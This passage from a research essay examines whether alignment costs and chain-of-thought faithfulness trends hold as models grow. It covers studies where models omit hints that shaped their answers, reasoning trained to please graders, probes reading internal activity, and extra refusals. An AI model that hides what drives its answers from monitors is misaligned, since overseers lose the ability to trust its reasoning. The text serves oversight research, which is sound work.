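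*The Alignment Veto* (2025) found something similar for a different drawback, the extra refusals that models give to sensitive cultural questions. Across 17 models, these refusals had no clear relationship with model size (a correlation of 0.17), but within two model families they increased with each stage of training.

The loss of reasoning ability was still a research problem in 2026. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts to fix it, such as freezing the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) tries to avoid the loss by choosing training examples of moderate difficulty. The size trend may well have held under gentle training, but the prediction that large models would lose nothing failed when the training method changed. Askell and colleagues had written that their result didn't mean more intensive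 interventions would cause no loss.

### Whether larger models rely less on their written reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues asked models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters the same questions with and without a chain of thought. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably hadn't needed the chain of thought. On seven of eight multiple-choice tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model. On addition problems, answers changed less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier.

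Lanham and colleagues suggest that a capable model can often work out an easy answer before it writes anything. The trend was reversed among the smallest models on most of the multiple-choice tasks, probably because they couldn't make use of written reasoning. A reader in 2023 would have predicted that, beyond a certain size, chains of thought would become less and less informative about how a model reached its answers.

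Some tasks left little room for the answer to change. On easy school science questions, the 175-billion-parameter model scored 96 percent both with and without reasoning. On algebra problems, where reasoning raised its score from 28 to 43 percent, cutting the reasoning short changed the answer much more often.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the size test on three other model families in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. Some showed a similar trend, but it began at different sizes, about 1 billion parameters in one family and below 7 billion in Llama 2. Some small models also tended to pick the same answer letter whatever the question, which made it look as if they didn't need their reasoning.

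Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each model's score by how often it picked the same letter after they shuffled the options. The corrected score closely tracked accuracy (R² = 0.74), which made them doubt that it measured reliance on reasoning at all. Some of that relationship comes from the formula, because an accurate model picks the right answer under its new letter and so repeats its original letter less often, which lowers the divisor and raises the score.

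Tests of reasoning models then seemed to contradict the old prediction. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to questions, like the hints that Xiong and colleagues later used. When a professor's supposed opinion changed the model's answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the influence 59 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3, built from the same pretrained model but without the same reasoning training, did so 7 percent of the time. Smaller distilled models tended to acknowledge cues less often than larger ones, the opposite of what the 2023 trend might suggest.

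Other results were less encouraging. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) found acknowledgement rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off, much as monitorability did in the runs by Xiong and colleagues.

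The new training method seems to have made a difference. Chua and Evans gave DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 the same test, so a difference in tests can't explain the gap between 59 and 7 percent. They suggest that older models learned to leave out cues because their training rewarded reasoning that looked good to a grader. When they had GPT-4o grade pairs of responses with the same answer, it usually preferred the one that didn't acknowledge the cue.

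But the tests had changed too. Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, whereas Chua and Evans tested whether that reasoning mentions something that influenced the answer. A model that had already settled on D could write "the professor says D, so D" and pass the newer test but fail the older one.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, revisited the older question with reasoning models. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict its final answer partway through the reasoning. On MMLU, the probes could predict the answers of larger DeepSeek-R1 models earlier, so the 2023 trend reappeared under a similar kind of test. The models ranged from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, although those with 7, 14 and 32 billion gave similar results. The largest model also differed from the others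 in training, because it learned through reinforcement learning and they learned to imitate it.

On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the probes' accuracy started near chance even for the largest model and rose as the reasoning went on. The model apparently needed the reasoning to answer these questions, as Lanham and colleagues' explanation would predict. Boppana and colleagues left these questions out of the size comparison because they were too hard for the smaller models, so that comparison doesn't show whether the trend holds on them.

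Size matters much less when the models also differ in training. Young tested 12 reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Their acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and were almost unrelated to the number of parameters active at once (R² = 0.07). Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3 and 81.0 percent. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether individual steps affect the answer and also found that size didn't predict the result. Reinforcement learning on reasoning was the best predictor, although Grok and Gemini models didn't fit the pattern.

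The conclusion can change depending on how capability is measured. Across Young's models, accuracy on the original questions and acknowledgement of hints have a rank correlation of 0.76, so the more accurate models generally acknowledged hints more often. A forecaster who measured capability by accuracy would expect acknowledgement to increase with capability, but one who used active parameters would expect no change. Neither could rule out that the more accurate models had better training.

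Small changes to the test can also matter more than model size. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8 percent of the time in Young's study, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The rate also depends on which text is searched. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers.

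### Four tests for an extrapolation

These cases suggest four things to check before extending a trend to a stronger model:

- **A constant training method.** The alignment results changed greatly with the safety examples, even in the same model.
- **Several model sizes.** The alignment tax changed sign somewhere below 13 billion parameters, which nobody could have learned from one or two small models.
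- **Tasks far from the accuracy ceiling.** A model that already gets 96 percent of questions right has little room to reveal a change.
- **A known mechanism.** Lanham and colleagues' explanation correctly suggested that reasoning would matter more on harder questions. Bai and colleagues thought larger models might lose less because they forget less during further training, but that idea gave no warning about training on short refusals.

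Even a trend measured across several model sizes may not predict how larger models behave. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) models the effort needed to fix each kind of safety problem as $aN^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the model's size or another measure of capability. Canale proves that if the total effort is a sum of such terms with different exponents, a curve fitted to small models will underestimate how steeply effort rises in large ones. This happens because the term with the largest exponent can be negligible in small models but dominate the total in large ones.

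Suppose the cost of making a model legible has two parts:

$$B(N) = N^{0.5} + 0.01\,N^{1.5}$$

Here $N$ is the model's size relative to the smallest model tested. The cost is about 1.0 at $N = 1$ and 3.5 at $N = 10$. A power law fitted to those two points predicts a cost of about 142 at $N = 10{,}000$, but the true cost is 10,100. The theorem applies only when every part adds to the cost, so it wouldn't cover the alignment results of 2021 and 2022, where benefits outweighed the cost in larger models.

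The table applies the four tests to the grade-school tax and to three of the studies of reasoning and legibility.

| Evidence | Constant method | Model sizes | Room below the ceiling | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school experiment by Kirchner and colleagues | No, if newer models write their working separately | One prover | Yes for that model, probably not for current ones | Suspected, not isolated |
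| Language rule tested by Qi and colleagues | Yes for four distilled DeepSeek models | Four, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | Yes on AIME | Partly known: reasoning in a weaker language |
| Reward for usable reasoning tested by Lee and colleagues | Uncertain for models with far more reinforcement learning | One, with 7 billion parameters | Yes on most benchmarks | Unclear: the reward also trained correctness |
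| Comparison of 12 finished models by Roytburg and colleagues | No | 12, from several companies | No, every model had answered the questions correctly | Unclear: training for brevity is one possibility |

The grade-school result is a weak basis for forecasting the loss in more capable models. It comes from only one prover, so it can't show how the loss changes with size, and applying the 20-point figure to a stronger model assumes that size makes no difference. The most likely cause of the loss is that one text had to serve as both working and solution, which isn't true of a reasoning model that can write up its answer separately.

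The language rule comes closest to showing a trend that held up on larger models, but its results aren't clear either. On AIME, the loss in log-odds rose and then fell as the DeepSeek models got larger. DeepSeek-AI's language-consistency comparison covered only one model, so it can't show how the loss changes with size.

### Few cases, chosen in hindsight

Two cases can't show how often extrapolations fail, and they may be too few to support any rule. The four tests come from the same cases they are supposed to explain, and someone who picked different trends might have ended up with different tests. Neither case is about a legibility tax.

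But most of the tests don't depend on these cases. A single model can't show a trend with size, a model that already scores near 100 percent can't improve much, and keeping the method constant is ordinary experimental practice. Only the value of a known mechanism is supported mainly by these cases, so it deserves the least confidence.

Canale's survey covers a wider sample of trends, across seven areas including jailbreaks, sycophancy and deception, though it wasn't compiled with legibility in mind. In five of the areas, some studies report that problems get worse as models get larger, and others report that they get better. This conflict doesn't show which studies were wrong, since they often measured different things, but it is a good reason to distrust any single trend.

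Canale also guarded against hindsight by fixing the rules of analysis before running the experiments. One experiment used the same training recipe on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size, while the compute needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew as $N^{0.48}$, or about 39 percent for each doubling of model size. In both cases compute rose faster with size among the largest models, so a fit to the smaller ones would have underestimated the compute the largest needed. These figures are closer to Leike's development tax than to lost performance. But researchers could use the same design to measure a legibility tax by training models of many sizes to the same legibility level and recording how much accuracy each one lost.

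One older result concerns legibility directly. Lanham and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase the 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task. A reader would have predicted that plain rewording would still have little effect on accuracy in later models. Anthropic's paraphrasing experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet two years later matched that prediction, despite the change in training method. In both experiments, though, the reasoning was already readable before it was paraphrased.
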